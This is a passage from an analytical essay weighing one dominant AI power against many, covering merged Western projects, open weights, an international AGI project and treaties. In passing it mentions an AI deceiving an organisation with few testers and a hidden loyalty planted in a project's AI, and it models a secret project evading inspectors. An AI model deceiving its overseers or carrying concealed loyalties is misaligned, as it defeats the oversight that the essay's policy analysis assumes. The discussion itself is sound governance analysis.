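The case for many AIs is therefore strongest when nobody knows how to align an AI. If alignment improves, the risk of war matters more, although better alignment might also make wars rarer.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* is more concerned about a single organisation controlling AI. Such an organisation could impose its values permanently, or slowly drift from its original purpose. With so much power at stake, the most ruthless people might rise to the top. The organisation would also have fewer independent testers than a whole industry, so an AI could deceive it more easily.

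The essay adds that unipolar government has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide. If Bales is right that the world has never been unipolar, these governments must have had rivals abroad but none at home. They are good evidence that unchecked rulers abuse their own people. But they also show that foreign powers often failed to prevent the abuse, so having several powers may protect people less than the essay suggests.

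It accepts that a multipolar world has serious dangers too, including the spread of weapons, repeated attempts at takeover, and *multipolar traps*, in which everyone follows their own interest and ends up worse off. One remedy it proposes is to give people AI representatives that seek and negotiate deals, and check one another's code to see whether the other side will comply. Another is to build software from isolated parts, each with access only to what it needs. The operating-system core seL4 works this way, and systems that used it withstood an attack exercise run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

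These tools could help many powers coexist, but they only partly solve the problem. Although isolation limits what an attacker gains by breaking into one component, it doesn't stop a government from using its own AI against a neighbour. Easier negotiation helps most when both sides want a deal and expect it to last.

### Why one might be safer

A good singleton of the kind Bostrom favours could stop dangerous AI projects as well as arms races. If each new project had a 2 percent chance of producing an AI that destroyed humanity, 50 projects would have about a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. A singleton that arose safely could forbid most of those projects.

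This argument assumes that existing AIs couldn't stop a new, hostile one. If they could, additional projects would be much less dangerous and might even strengthen the defence. It also assumes that the singleton is good. A singleton that suppressed every rival project would prevent those projects from going wrong, but it would also prevent anyone from building an AI able to resist it.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions a version of the case for one dominant AI that depends on who is ahead. It says the United States might now be able to take over and lock in Enlightenment values worldwide, but could lose the chance if China catches up. But voters, courts, allies and rivals now restrain American leaders. If AI let those leaders ignore all of these, the country's present values would be a poor guide to how they would behave.

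### Who rules and whether promises hold

Whether one dominant AI or many would be safer depends less on the number of powers than on who would dominate, if one did, and whether agreements would hold if there were many. An accountable world government with a well-tested AI would probably be safer than a dozen hostile states that couldn't trust any agreement, but a dictator with an AI that nobody else could inspect would probably be more dangerous than a dozen states that could verify and enforce their agreements. People who compare the two worlds can easily set the best version of one against the worst version of the other.

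If people don't know which version they would get, the possibility of changing course is a reason to prefer several powers. Independent states can later merge or give some of their authority to a common body. A singleton could also divide its power, but nobody could force it to. Being able to change course matters little, however, if a war or an engineered pandemic is likely to kill everyone before the states reach an agreement.

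Governments and companies also rarely get to choose directly between "one" and "many." Their decisions change one of the counts and leave the others unchanged.

| Choice | What it changes | Risk it reduces | Risk it increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the Western AGI developers | Fewer developers, but rival states remain | Races between Western companies | Power concentration |
| Publish the weights of leading models | More people and groups control AI | Control of AI by a few companies | Misuse by many people |
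| Build AGI through an international project | Several states share one developer | Races between member states | Everyone's exposure to one misaligned system |
| Sign a treaty among rivals | Developers and states stay separate | Races between the signatories | A sudden lead for a state that cheats |

### One Western project or several

Some proposals would merge the leading Western developers into one project with close ties to the American government. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar argue that this would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. They also argue that it would remove some useful competition, because separate companies have reasons to inspect one another's systems and publish safety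 research, partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

The project could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. If it pooled the West's computing power, the lead might grow, leaving more time for caution. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause at the most dangerous moment.

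Armstrong and colleagues' race model illustrates how easily these effects could cancel out. Five moderately hostile teams (an enmity of 0.5) that know one another's strength face an average disaster risk of 45 percent, compared with 42 percent for two teams that consider defeat as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). Reducing the number of teams would therefore help little if it turned commercial competition into a confrontation between states.

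A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation would be more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing the technology than to stop China, which would have the skill to steal it and a stronger motive to try.

They see power concentration as the main drawback of a single project. No other Western developer would have the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty in the project's AI. The project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A government could require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and could ban it from lobbying or investing in the media. But without competitors, it wouldn't have to sell good products to survive, so it would do so only as long as somebody enforced the rules.

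Forethought's best guess is that this danger makes one Western project worse than several, though it considers the question very uncertain. The guess relies partly on the idea that regulation could restrain races between Western companies. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Leading companies asked for such rules, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

The case for merging several AI projects is stronger if they would otherwise race without effective regulation, and weaker if the merged project would answer to a president whom nobody else could restrain.

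### Open or closed weights

A developer can't take back weights it has published, so a government can't monopolize an open model by taking over the company. Open weights therefore reduce the power of a few controllers, but they also give more people a system without reliable safeguards.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for opening models up earlier, because many users will find faults that a company's own testers miss. This is a better argument for wide testing than for publishing weights. Outsiders can find many faults by using a model on the developer's computers, and the developer can then fix them for everyone at once. A downloaded copy keeps its faults until its owner replaces it. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, but a developer could give them to selected laboratories without publishing them.

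Open weights may also add less independence than one would expect from the number of users. If ten thousand organisations adapt the same model, their versions may all inherit the same fault, even though no one controls them all. An open model would not necessarily restrain the leading company either. If that company kept to itself an AI that was rapidly speeding up its research, everyone else would be relying on models that were months old.

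We can't tell from the Delphi study whether the extra risk of misuse is worth accepting, because its category of weapons and cyberattacks, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, combines national weapons programmes with lone attackers using ready-made tools. Open weights would probably help lone attackers more, since a large state can build its own models or steal somebody else's.

### An international project

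Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether several governments should develop AGI together. The researchers describe it as work in progress and don't currently plan to take it further. One part, *An international project to develop AGI*, weighs the advantages and disadvantages and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

A Forethought podcast about the series discusses a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that began building a global satellite network in the 1960s. Under this model, governments would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a scientific project. The podcast also covers which voting rules might make the coalition workable.

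Those rules could matter enormously. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had set it up as one. The states that had joined the project would then share control of the world, and other states would have little say.

Suppose the United States had 40 percent of the votes and six partners had 10 percent each. If decisions required more than half of the votes, the United States would need the support of two partners to pass a proposal. If they required three quarters, it would need four. The members could also require different shares of the vote for different decisions, such as three quarters to train a more powerful model but only 30 percent to stop the training. The United States alone or any three partners could then stop it.

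If all of a joint project's data centres were in the United States and only American staff could operate them, the other members might win a vote to stop the AI but be unable to enforce the decision. Control of the project is multipolar only if several members could physically prevent the AI's use. Giving each of them that power would make a coup harder, but it could also let one hostile member sabotage the project.

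An international project would reduce racing among its members, but everyone would depend more on one system being aligned. If China stayed out, the race with China would continue, and the main difference from a Western project would be that more governments could restrain it. If China joined, that race might end, but no comparable developer would remain outside the project to notice a fault it had missed.

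### A treaty among rivals

A treaty could slow an AI race without merging the competitors. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes a future in which governments agree to limit AI development and monitor hardware to verify compliance. He gives humanity a 25 to 30 percent chance of achieving this. Beyond slowing development, he wants democratic processes to decide what values superintelligent AIs should have, because he expects a handful of these AIs to control almost everything.

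Lifland's 2026 proposal would also lead to a treaty, which the United States would negotiate after pausing first. Compared with an international project, a treaty would leave each country with its own developers, who could examine one another's work and wouldn't all share one system's faults. But there would also be more places where an accident, a theft or a coup could happen. A limit on training new models, for example, wouldn't stop a president from using existing ones to seize power.

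The greatest danger of a treaty is that one state will secretly continue while the others hold back. Suppose a hidden project needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of discovering it each month. The project has about a 28 percent chance of staying hidden for all 12 months (0.9¹²). If AI made the research ten times faster, the project would need about five weeks, and its chance of staying hidden would rise to about 88 percent.

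Faster AI progress would undermine a treaty even if inspectors worked as well as before, because a secret project could succeed before they found it. Governments could compensate by constantly monitoring large data centres or by limiting the use of AI to speed up AI research. They would need to agree on these measures before progress became that fast.
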